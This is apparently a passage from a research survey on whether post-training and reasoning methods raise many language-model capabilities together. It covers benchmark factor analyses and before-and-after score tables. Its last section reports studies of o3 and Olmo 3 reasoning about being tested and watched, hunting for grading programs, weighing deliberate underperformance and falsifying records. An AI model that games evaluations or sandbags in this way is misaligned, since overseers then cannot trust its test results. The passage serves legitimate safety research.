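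Mao and colleagues' study is the closest existing version. It covers several kinds of training and three tasks, none of which tests persuasion or situational awareness. A larger grid would have to avoid a problem with checkpoints saved partway through training. *EvoLM* (2025) found that a checkpoint taken at 20 or 40 billion tokens of a longer run did worse than a model trained on only that many tokens, because the checkpoint had missed the final stage, in which developers reduce the size of each update. The chess team's follow-up on mathematics dealt with this by giving each checkpoint its own short finishing stage. Every checkpoint should also get the same midtraining, or a change in data will look like the effect of more pretraining.

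Suitable models exist, although Sun and Dredze complained in *Amuro & Char* (2024) that very few developers released intermediate checkpoints. Liu and Sun's team could draw on OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion weights), Olmo 3 (7 billion), Amber and Crystal (7 billion each) and the older Pythia models (up to 12 billion). OpenLLaMA and SmolLM2 also have usable checkpoints. Olmo 3 is probably the best starting point, because Ettinger and colleagues also released their reinforcement-learning method and about 100,000 prompts covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat. Researchers could train on each subject separately and compare the order in which training unlocks capabilities. Other researchers have already used OLMo checkpoints to study situational awareness, which a later section covers.

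Persuasion would be the most expensive capability to test. Ten checkpoints, four training recipes and three repeats of each make 120 models, and testing each on 300 people would take 36,000 participants. Researchers could greatly reduce that number by testing persuasion on a second model for all 120, and recruiting people only for the checkpoints where the order of unlocking seems to change.

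## Whether one general ability lies behind benchmark scores

Researchers have tested hundreds of finished models on the same benchmarks, though nobody has tested every combination of checkpoint and training recipe. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and a single number per model can often summarize most of the differences between them. This pattern could come from a shared underlying ability, which would let one new method release many abilities at once. It would also appear if newer and larger models were better at everything developers train for.

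### From scores to a general factor

The eight models in this table are invented, as are their percentage scores on three tests.

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| B | 2023 | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 2023 | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| D | 2023 | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| E | 2025 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| F | 2025 | 65 | 55 | 55 |
| G | 2025 | 55 | 65 | 55 |
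| H | 2025 | 55 | 55 | 65 |

Subtracting a test's average from each of its scores and dividing by the test's standard deviation gives standardized scores, *z*. The correlation between two tests is the average, across models, of the product of their *z* scores. It is 1 if scores on the two tests rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 if a high score on one doesn't help predict whether the score on the other is above or below average. In this table, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.9.

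Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the *z* scores that varies most from model to model. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the best weights are equal, and this first component captures a share

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

of the total variance. Here that is (1 + 2 × 0.9)/3, or 93%, so one number per model nearly reproduces the table. Later components capture what is left. To judge which components are real, researchers often repeat the calculation on random data of the same shape and keep only those that are larger than chance would produce.

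Factor analysis instead starts with a hypothesis about where the scores come from. With one factor, the score on test *j* is

*z*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*g* + *e*ⱼ,

where *g* is the model's general ability, *λ*ⱼ is the test's loading (how strongly it depends on *g*) and *e*ⱼ is whatever is peculiar to the test. Two tests then correlate at the product of their loadings, so three loadings of about 0.95 would explain the table. A factor model can fit badly, because a few loadings have to reproduce many correlations. Principal component analysis always returns a first component, whether or not it means anything.

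Psychologists have used such methods on people since Charles Spearman's work in 1904. They still disagree about what causes the general factor they find, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Spearman attributed this factor to a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson replied that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with other tests.

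Neither explanation is necessary to account for the invented table. Every correlation is exactly zero among the four models from 2023 and also among the four from 2025, so the apparent "general ability" comes entirely from the difference between the two years.

### The first analyses of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from a public benchmark collection. The researchers believed it was the first such study. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the raw skill of predicting text). A one-factor model was too simple, although the three factors were moderately correlated. With only 29 models, the statistical fit was poor, but a second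 method designed for small samples grouped the tasks in almost the same way.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a much stronger general factor. They removed near-duplicates from 3,862 models on a public leaderboard, which left 591. Scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. They had expected four narrower factors, including one for reasoning and one for mathematics, but found only one, which combined reading with specialized knowledge.

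Some of that strength probably came from the choice of tests. All 12 were verbal or mathematical, and a few were nearly the same test. Scores on the European and American history tests, for example, correlated at 0.97. Ilić and Gignac say this narrowness may have inflated the general factor. They also leave open whether the factor represents intelligence or only achievement, meaning skills that models acquired because their training covered them.

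These two studies mixed base models with post-trained ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) restricted the main analysis in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* to 77 base models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes built in the same way. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. A strong common dimension therefore exists before any post-training. Within each family it also rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute *C*:

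*S* = *θ* log *C* + *ν*.

Here *S* is the model's position on the component, and *θ* and *ν* describe how efficiently that family turns compute into capability. Ruan and colleagues then predicted performance on harder tasks by putting a weighted sum of the first few components through an S-shaped curve. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. They also predicted how much step-by-step reasoning in the prompt would help larger models. This is good evidence that pretraining improves many abilities together and that a technique's benefit depends on the base model, but it doesn't show that the technique itself improves many abilities together.

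### Epoch AI's index and its second component

Epoch AI uses the common dimension to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which jointly estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model scores higher if it does better on harder benchmarks. The capability estimates rise linearly over time, even though the calculation uses no dates.

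Epoch AI's principal component analysis of the underlying data gives a less clear result than the earlier studies. The first component captures only about half the variance. All its main weights are positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for a set of hard science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark. The second component is barely larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weight to operating a computer, doing simulated office work and running a factory in a video game, and negative weight to visual tests and the hardest mathematics. Several versions of Claude Sonnet are at one end of this component and GPT-5 is at the other.

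The wider range of tests probably explains much of the drop from the 80% that Ruan and colleagues found. The true common component may be even smaller, because most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, and the analysis filled in each missing score with an average from the five most similar models. This tends to make models look more consistent than they are.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared benchmarks two at a time using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. If abilities were largely separate, the median for different categories should have been much lower. But some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates pushes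 correlations up. One benchmark of task length covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

In 2026 other researchers extended the index to four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. Four axes predicted left-out scores much better than one did. However, only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, including that each release in a model family probably improves on the last. That assumption is reasonable for forecasting, but it makes the result weaker evidence that abilities improve together.

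### Removing size and release date

Krakauer tested how much of the common component comes from the passage of time. For 19 models with scores on all of five well-known benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and repeated the analysis on each model's distance above or below the line. The first component's share dropped to 77%, and all the correlations between benchmarks remained positive. So the general factor in real data, unlike the one in the invented table, does not come only from release date.

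The factor also seemed to weaken. It explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from the next six months. Krakauer attributes this to laboratories specializing in different things, but each figure is based on only seven models, so the decline could easily be chance. After reasoning models arrived, the share fell further, to 64% on a set of four benchmarks, though this comes from only four models. No second component passed the comparison with random data in any period that had enough models to test.

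Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which gains in one skill come with losses in another. His evidence is that once he had removed the factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing the factor would produce most of this pattern even without trade-offs. If a component weights all *K* tests about equally, removing it leaves each model with scores that add up to roughly zero, so a model left above average on one test must be below average on others. If the leftover scores vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be close to −1/(*K* − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. The correlations that stayed positive, including those between competition mathematics and hard science questions and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

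In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the single general factor is an illusion and mainly a proxy for model size. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. In a standard factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. When he used an S-shaped relation between ability and score and included the size of the language models in the analysis, that factor split into two large factors and a smaller third.

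His own results support a weaker conclusion. A version that used the S-shaped relation but left out size produced nearly the same three factors, so the change of scale seems to have split the dominant factor, not the allowance for size. Size explained a little under half of the variation in the original factor. Allowing for size in each task separately lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial.

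The three factors may be better evidence about the order in which abilities appear than about whether one general ability lies behind them. Scores on the first factor, which covers tasks such as counting objects, begin to rise in small models. The second factor covers sarcasm and everyday causes and rises later, and the third covers keeping track of several changes in sequence and appears mostly in the largest models. This pattern resembles a fixed order under pretraining, but it isn't evidence of whether post-training would preserve that order.

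### Across models and within one model

Correlations between benchmarks reflect differences between models, whereas an elicitation jump is a change within one model. The correlations therefore do not show that improving one capability in a model would improve the others. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren of different ages, but teaching a child to read does not affect their shoe size.

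Suppose a developer gives model B in the invented table reasoning training, and its mathematics score rises from 35 to 65. Its planning score could just as well stay at 25 as rise to about 63, the score implied by the pattern across all eight models. That pattern arose because the 2025 models were better at everything, and reasoning training does not make model B equivalent to one of them.

Controlling for release date doesn't solve the problem, because models released in the same month also differ in size, data and budget. In Burnham's "contingent" world, a rich lab's models would still beat a poorer lab's on every test, because the rich lab can pay for more kinds of training.

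Correlations can also fail to show several capabilities being released at once. Adding 20 points to every score in the invented table leaves all the correlations unchanged. If a new method raised every model's mathematics, planning and persuasion scores by the same amount, factor analysis would give the same result before and after the change. Only comparing the old scores with the new ones would reveal the gain.

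The compute-equivalent gains from earlier sections provide a more direct test. If one number *S* determined every score, and *S* rose with the logarithm of compute, then a technique that raised *S* would be equivalent to the same increase in compute on every test. But Toolformer's tools and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning were equivalent to far more compute on some tests than on others. One dimension therefore describes the effect of elicitation badly, even though it fits the effect of more pretraining fairly well.

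### Before-and-after pairs

A good test would measure the same set of abilities in many base models before and after one change in post-training or scaffolding. Researchers could then run a component analysis on the gains instead of the scores. If the change releases abilities together, models that gain most on the rewarded tasks should also gain most on the others, and one component should capture most of the variation in the gains. If release is uneven, the gains should split into groups that depend on what the training rewarded. Researchers would also need to look at the average gain on each test, because a gain that is the same for every model creates no correlation.

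No published factor study has this design, but Burnell and colleagues' data contain a few rough pairs. Each pair consists of a GPT-3 model and the InstructGPT model with the same size name, which had further training to follow instructions. The table shows each pair's factor scores before and after that training, in units of roughly one standard deviation across all 29 models.

| Size name | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
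|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest) | −2.22 → −2.02 | −0.51 → −4.00 | −0.57 → −0.54 |
| Babbage | −1.38 → −1.20 | −0.14 → −1.65 | −0.57 → −0.58 |
| Curie | −0.34 → −0.19 | 0.10 → −0.99 | −0.44 → −0.49 |

Comprehension and language modelling had a correlation of +0.43 across the 29 models, but they moved in opposite directions within all three pairs. Instruction tuning was also associated with better reasoning across the full set (+0.44), yet reasoning hardly changed in any of the pairs. The association depends heavily on the two largest InstructGPT models, which scored more than three units above the largest GPT-3 on reasoning and somewhat higher on the other two factors. Instruction tuning could have released several capabilities at once, but only in large models. The higher scores could also come from pretraining, because OpenAI built those two models on a newer base model that had been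 trained on code.

Some of the drop in language modelling may be a change in propensity rather than a loss of ability, because the tests measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, and instruction tuning trains it to stop doing that.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed a general factor in the benchmark scores of 156 models. They also gave models matrix puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and fills in the missing one. Where a model allowed it, they compared its scores with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else. With reasoning off, scores rose on the multiple-choice text version, but the results for free answers and for images were mixed.

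They suggest that wrong options distract a model that thinks for a long time. In some models, long reasoning had also used up the space for an answer, which is a limit of the set-up more than of the ability. Although there was a strong general factor across models, a change within a model still helped on one version of a test and not on another. Performance also depended on small details of format. When Haznitrama and colleagues removed the options from the text puzzles and asked for a written answer, GPT-5's score rose from 54% to about 61% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56% to about 39%.

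Epoch AI's component analysis doesn't compare the same model at different reasoning settings, although some of its data would allow this. When a model had scores at several settings, Epoch AI kept only the best. This is sensible for ranking models, but it leaves out the difference that longer thinking made.

### Abilities missing from the data

A factor analysis can only describe the tests included in it. The studies above mostly cover knowledge, mathematics, programming and reading. Newer data include planning through agent tasks, and Epoch AI's second component suggests that scores on these tasks vary partly independently of scores on other tests. Ilić and Gignac state that they did not assess awareness, and Kearns says his tasks do not assess safety. None of the factors or axes these researchers identified represents persuasion. A laboratory's report that a model's general capability has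 risen therefore gives little direct information about awareness and persuasion, two of the three abilities at issue here.

Epoch AI proposes testing the general factor with a benchmark that measures something unusual that models have not trained on. Outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Persuading people and recognizing when one is being tested are still good candidates, because few developers sell either ability as a product. If scores on both correlated with the general factor among models of similar size and date, that would be stronger evidence for a general ability than another correlation between mathematics and programming.

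*AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. The factor remained when the researchers left out a domain, analysed random subsets of 60 models, or controlled for abstract reasoning ability. Open-ended tasks may therefore share a dimension that reasoning scores do not capture. If persuasion belongs to that dimension, a method that improves reasoning could improve persuasion much less.

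## What moved together from instruction tuning to reasoning models

Scores from before and after a change show what it did to one model, which a factor analysis across models does not. Researchers have published such scores for most of the large elicitation jumps since 2022. The most useful pairs of scores come from models that share a base model, or from the same weights used in two ways. Nearly all these scores are for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing, which developers were trying to sell or already had tests for.

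### Instruction tuning

OpenAI built InstructGPT on GPT-3, so the two share their pretraining. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, then used the contractors' rankings of outputs for reinforcement learning from human feedback. This took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. This preference rate fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers, so better prompting alone would have achieved part of the gain.

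On questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 69%. Some of this kind of gain comes from a change in how the model tends to answer rather than in what it can do. When one version of the model was told to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 94% of its answers were true, but only 59% were both true and informative.

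Reinforcement learning lowered other scores in the first version. SQuAD, a reading test, fell from 64 to 44, DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, fell from 28 to 13, and translation from French fell from 39 to 24. Ouyang and colleagues then mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which raised the three scores to 60, 15 and 34. With a few solved examples in the prompt, this second version scored 33 on DROP to GPT-3's 35, so it could still do the task and mostly needed to be shown the format. The first version stayed well behind GPT-3 even with examples, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain all of its losses.

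Some of InstructGPT's gains extended to kinds of requests that were rare in its fine-tuning data. It answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though it often replied in English. GPT-3 could also do these tasks, but it needed more careful prompting. This suggests that training on a narrow set of requests can release a general habit of doing what the user asks, which makes many existing abilities easier to reach at once. The paper's public tests did not cover planning, persuasion or self-knowledge, so they leave open whether those abilities also became easier to reach.

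### Worked reasoning in the prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed only the prompt. For most of their mathematics tests, they showed a model eight example problems, either with bare answers or with the reasoning written out. Including the reasoning raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school problems. On ASDiv, another set of school problems, the score rose only from 72.1% to 73.9%, despite plenty of room to improve. The gain was also minimal on a commonsense test called CSQA.

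This jump included an early test of planning, in which the model had to turn a request such as "bring me something that isn't a fruit" into a sequence of robot actions: find an energy bar, pick it up, find the user, put it down. Written reasoning helped there too, but the planning was shallow, and the examples in the prompt had already shown the model how to set out a plan.

Two further experiments help explain why the gains were uneven. Wei and colleagues had the models write a row of dots in place of reasoning, which gave them extra computation but no intermediate results. They also had the models write their reasoning after the answer, to test whether the examples were only helping them recall relevant knowledge. Neither did much better than the ordinary prompt. The benefit therefore seems to come from using one step to work out the next, which helps little on a task with only one step.

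Most models with fewer than 10 billion weights got worse when prompted to write out their reasoning. The 8-billion-weight version of LaMDA, an older Google model, scored 3.2% on GSM8K without written reasoning and 1.6% with it. Small models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. A prompt that releases an ability in one model can therefore suppress it in a weaker one.

### GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI's first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. OpenAI has not disclosed o1's base model or training data, so comparing it with GPT-4o isolates the effect of post-training less well than comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for both o1 and GPT-4o. From the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to the December version of o1, scores rose from 9% to 79% on AIME competition mathematics, from 33% to 63% on a programming benchmark, and from 38% to 47%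 on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts. Extra computation without reasoning training explains little of the gain in mathematics, since taking the majority answer from 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score only to 13%.

The smaller o1-mini was much better than GPT-4o at mathematics but much worse at recalling facts. It scored 64% on AIME, about seven times GPT-4o's score, and 7% on SimpleQA, less than a fifth of GPT-4o's. Reasoning training can make a small model very good at mathematics, but it can't add facts that the model never stored.

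OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives a starting point for these abilities. The evaluation group Apollo Research rated GPT-4o's self-knowledge as moderate, based on the Situational Awareness Dataset. It rated the model as strong at answering questions about what other people believe, but weak at agent tasks that required it to exploit or create false beliefs and at tasks that required it to notice that it had to modify itself. Apollo used basic agents and put only modest effort into elicitation, so the weak ratings may partly reflect the scaffold. OpenAI put GPT-4o's text persuasion just inside its "medium" risk category. The model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive than professional human writing overall, but did better in three of twelve comparisons.

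GPT-4o therefore had knowledge about minds that it could not put to use, which is what one would expect if longer reasoning were the missing skill. Scores on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, only partly support this. In a typical false-belief question, somebody moves an object while a character is away, and the model must say where the character will look for it. In the true-belief version, the character knows where the object is. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reproduces these results from one such test, in percent:

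| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

As o3-mini thought for longer, its scores on false beliefs rose, but its scores on true beliefs fell by almost the same amount. Looking only at the false-belief column would make it seem that reasoning had released a new social ability. The model probably became more inclined to assume that the question was a trick, and no better at telling the two cases apart. o1 had a higher average than GPT-4o and also scored higher on two harder tests, so part of the difference between them looks real. On one of those tests, o1 scored the same at low and high effort. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) also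 found that neither reasoning models nor ordinary ones were consistently better, and that a simple prompt for step-by-step reasoning could put an ordinary model ahead.

Knowing what someone believes helps in persuading them, but a model can be persuasive without being good at finding this out. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), an early version of OpenAI's o1 was nearly perfect at a persuasion game when it could see what its target knew and wanted, but did poorly when it had to find out. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), the later model o3 also did worse than people when it had to find out what its target knew and wanted, but it was more persuasive than people when the task did not depend on uncovering hidden beliefs.

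*GameTraversalBenchmark* (2024) tested planning by having models navigate to a series of targets on game maps. In a single run, o1 reached the exact target about half the time, twice as often as GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4o, so some of this gain may not come from reasoning training.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek's models make a much better comparison because the company post-trained one base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, in several ways. V3 is the ordinary chat model. R1-Zero was post-trained only with reinforcement learning, using fixed rules to check its answers and their format. R1 combined reasoning training with supervised fine-tuning and rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

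The table gives scores in percent. The last column shows how much the odds of success changed from V3 to R1. This measure is rough because the questions in each test vary in difficulty.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 6.1 |
| Programming problems | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 3.4 |
| Open-ended answers, judged by a model | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 | 3.0 |
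| Fixing bugs in real software | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 1.3 |
| Factual recall, English | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 1.3 |
| Factual recall, Chinese | 68.0 | 66.4 | 63.7 | 0.8 |
| Following precise instructions | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 | 0.8 |

The factors run from 0.8 to 6.1, far from the large, equal multiplier that would release many abilities at once.

R1-Zero comes closest to the ideal experiment of one base model and one round of reasoning training. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 58.6% in the base model to 46.6%. It was also poor at open-ended answers. Some abilities that the training rules did not reward improved, including English factual recall, which rose from 20.1% in the base model to 30.3%. The training therefore affected abilities outside the rewarded subjects, but it improved some and worsened others.

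R1 writes far better than R1-Zero, and much of that gain came in the last stage of reinforcement learning, which included rewards from a model of human preferences. That stage raised the open-ended score from 62.1% to 87.6%, but AIME only from 78.1% to 79.8%. This looks like Burnham's contingent world, in which developers have to work on each improvement separately. Software repair fits too. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take too long to run, and they say R1 had not improved hugely there.

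However, R1 also did better than V3 on exam questions in the social sciences and humanities, which surprised Guo and colleagues. They suggest that long reasoning helps the model understand the question. If so, long reasoning could help a little with almost any task that involves understanding difficult text, including a description of the model's own situation.

Reasoning training can also change which requests a model complies with. Without DeepSeek's external safety filter, V3 gave unsafe answers to prompts designed to break its restrictions 36% of the time, and R1 did so 86% of the time. A test that depends on the model complying, such as one for manipulative persuasion, could show a large rise from greater compliance alone.

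V3 and R1 share a base model, but their post-training data differed, and R1 generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The gap between them therefore combines the effects of new data, reinforcement learning and inference-time compute.

### Switching thinking on and off

Hybrid models can answer with or without long thinking, using the same weights. Comparing the two modes rules out differences in training, so it isolates the effect of inference-time compute fairly well. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B scored 24% on AIME with thinking off and 63% with it on.

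However, the model still did some reasoning with thinking turned off, writing about 4,000 tokens per problem compared with 11,400 with it on. The true effect of thinking is therefore probably larger than the difference between the modes. Both modes also went through the same post-training, so the comparison leaves out anything that reasoning training adds to quick answers.

Some weaknesses remain when thinking is turned on. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judge sources. With thinking on or off, none treated a source with impossible statistics much differently from one with valid statistics. The models could do the arithmetic, but longer thinking did not prompt them to check the statistics. This matters for planning, where a model has to notice problems without being asked.

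*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) tests persuasion with thinking turned on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B. The models argue with other models, so the experiments can't show whether thinking makes them more convincing to people.

### What 2026 system cards add

Most 2026 models have several levels of reasoning effort, and developers sometimes report scores at more than one. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model scored about 11.5% on a very hard programming test at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed between 5% and 6% at every setting. Raising reasoning effort can therefore improve one model's score substantially while barely changing another's on the same test.

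Long-term planning may respond differently. Vending-Bench has a model run a simulated business, where it must order stock, set prices and stay solvent. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 did best on it at high effort rather than maximum effort. One benchmark with noisy results can't establish that too much thinking harms planning, but it is a reason not to assume that planning improves whenever programming does.

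System cards mostly measure situational awareness by counting what models write about being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. That figure would be much more useful with a low-effort figure for comparison.

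Even with both figures, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because a longer answer gives a model more chances to remark on the test. Suppose the chance of a remark is a constant 2% per 1,000 tokens. The chance of at least one remark is then 2% in a 1,000-token answer and about 40% in a 25,000-token answer (1 − 0.98²⁵). The rate would rise twentyfold with effort even though the model had become no better at recognizing tests. Asking the model directly in both modes whether a transcript comes from a test would avoid this problem.

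Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 compares model versions rather than effort settings. Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic found that this awareness had only modest effects on behavior. Sonnet 5 differs from the earlier models in more than its reasoning, so the increase can't be attributed to any one change.

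### The jumps side by side

The table lists the changes described above, in percent unless marked otherwise. An empty cell means that none of those results gives a size or direction of change, though someone may have run a test. The table omits Apollo's and OpenAI's ratings of GPT-4o because they are starting points rather than changes.

| Jump | Shared base? | Mathematics and code | Knowledge and writing | Situational awareness | Planning | Persuasion |
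|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to InstructGPT | Yes | | True and informative answers 25 → 69; reading score 64 → 60 (points) | | | |
| PaLM, with worked reasoning in the prompt | Same weights | School mathematics 18 → 57 | Commonsense: minimal gain | | Robot plans: some gain | |
| GPT-4o to o1 | Not disclosed | AIME 9 → 79; programming 33 → 63 | English recall 38 → 47 | | Map targets: twice as many reached, but against GPT-4 Turbo | |
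| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | Yes | AIME 39 → 80; programming 36 → 66 | English recall 25 → 30; Chinese recall 68 → 64; open-ended answers 70 → 88 | | | |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off to on | Same weights | AIME 24 → 63 | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5, low to maximum effort | Same weights | Hard programming 12 → 31 | | | Simulated business: best at high effort | |
| Earlier Claude models to Sonnet 5 | Not disclosed | | | Remarks about tests: significantly more | | |

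Judging by the filled cells, probably none of these methods raised every capability together. Mathematics scores rose sharply in every row that includes them, while scores for recall, reading and instruction following rose or fell slightly.

The empty cells prevent any such conclusion about situational awareness, planning and persuasion. To tell whether a method narrowed the gap between two of these capabilities, researchers need to know how much it improved each one, and no row gives both figures. Comparing rows within a column doesn't help, because each row uses different tests and different models. Persuasion or self-knowledge could also have jumped in late 2024 without the table showing it, so the blanks are not evidence that either stayed the same while mathematics improved sharply.

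Researchers could fairly easily produce one complete row with an open hybrid model. They could test the same weights on a self-knowledge quiz, planning puzzles and a persuasion task with human participants, once with thinking on and once with it off. To measure the effect of reasoning training too, they would need to run the same tests on a pair like V3 and R1.

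## How knowledge of its own situation grows during reinforcement learning

Few comparisons between finished models measure situational awareness, but researchers have also tested successive training checkpoints of two models, OpenAI's o3 and Olmo 3. Both models wrote more often about being in a test as reasoning training went on. This increase alone doesn't show whether they got better at recognizing tests, because a model can also just become more likely to write about them.

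### Remarks about tests in o3

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya analysed a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities, came before any safety training and included no alignment environments. They tested checkpoints on alignment evaluations, which give a model an opportunity to deceive or cheat. Over the course of this training, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on OpenAI's internal tests of hard engineering tasks, so the model had not just learned to call everything an alignment test.

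Metagaming rose on both kinds of evaluation. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge from outside the story to choose a character's actions. In a model, it means reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. Such reasoning counts even if the model is wrong about how the grading works or never decides whether it is in training, a test or real use. By the end of this training, o3's reasoning sometimes moved so freely between these possibilities that Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell which one the model believed. The category is broad enough to include considering whether hidden tests will run on a program after submission, which a careful human programmer might also do.

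Longer reasoning alone could produce more of these remarks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked this by looking at environments where reasoning length hardly changed. In one, where the model can falsify records to avoid a penalty, the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens per sample stayed about the same. Length therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though it may still contribute in other environments.

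The researchers also varied the model's incentives in a question-answering task. They told the model in both versions that it was being evaluated, but in one they said that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other that scoring below the threshold would. Remarks about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version, where the model has a reason to do badly on purpose. A fixed verbal habit would have appeared in both versions, since the prompts are nearly identical. However, a test that penalizes high scores is also more unusual, so the model may have been reacting partly to the oddness of the set-up.

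Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" were rare in the model's early reasoning, but later became more common and increasingly referred to overseers outside the story. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these words only through extensive manual reading, and a simple keyword search would have missed them. The model also searched its working files more often for a grading program. In many of the alignment scenarios, its rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about the same, even though it thought more about oversight.

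According to a footnote in the post, the researchers also showed o3 transcripts and asked it to tell tests from real use. Its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period. They suggest that training may have changed o3's propensity to bring up alignment tests, which rose tenfold in those scenarios, but not its capability to recognize them.

### Remarks about tests in Olmo 3

Outsiders cannot rerun the o3 experiments, but they can download Olmo 3's checkpoints from every stage of training. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and the UK AI Security Institute had already compared Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1, the version with three more weeks of reasoning training. Remarks about being in a test were nearly twice as common in Olmo 3.1's answers. Across all the models they studied, refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common in answers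 with such a remark than in answers without one.

Two other researchers then looked for the training stages that had introduced the remarks into Olmo 3. They collected eight answers to each of 444 prompts, 100 from each of four safety benchmarks and 44 from a fifth on the misuse of agents. They reused Goodfire's judge, a language model that reads Olmo 3's reasoning and must quote a passage in which Olmo 3 considers that it may be in a test.

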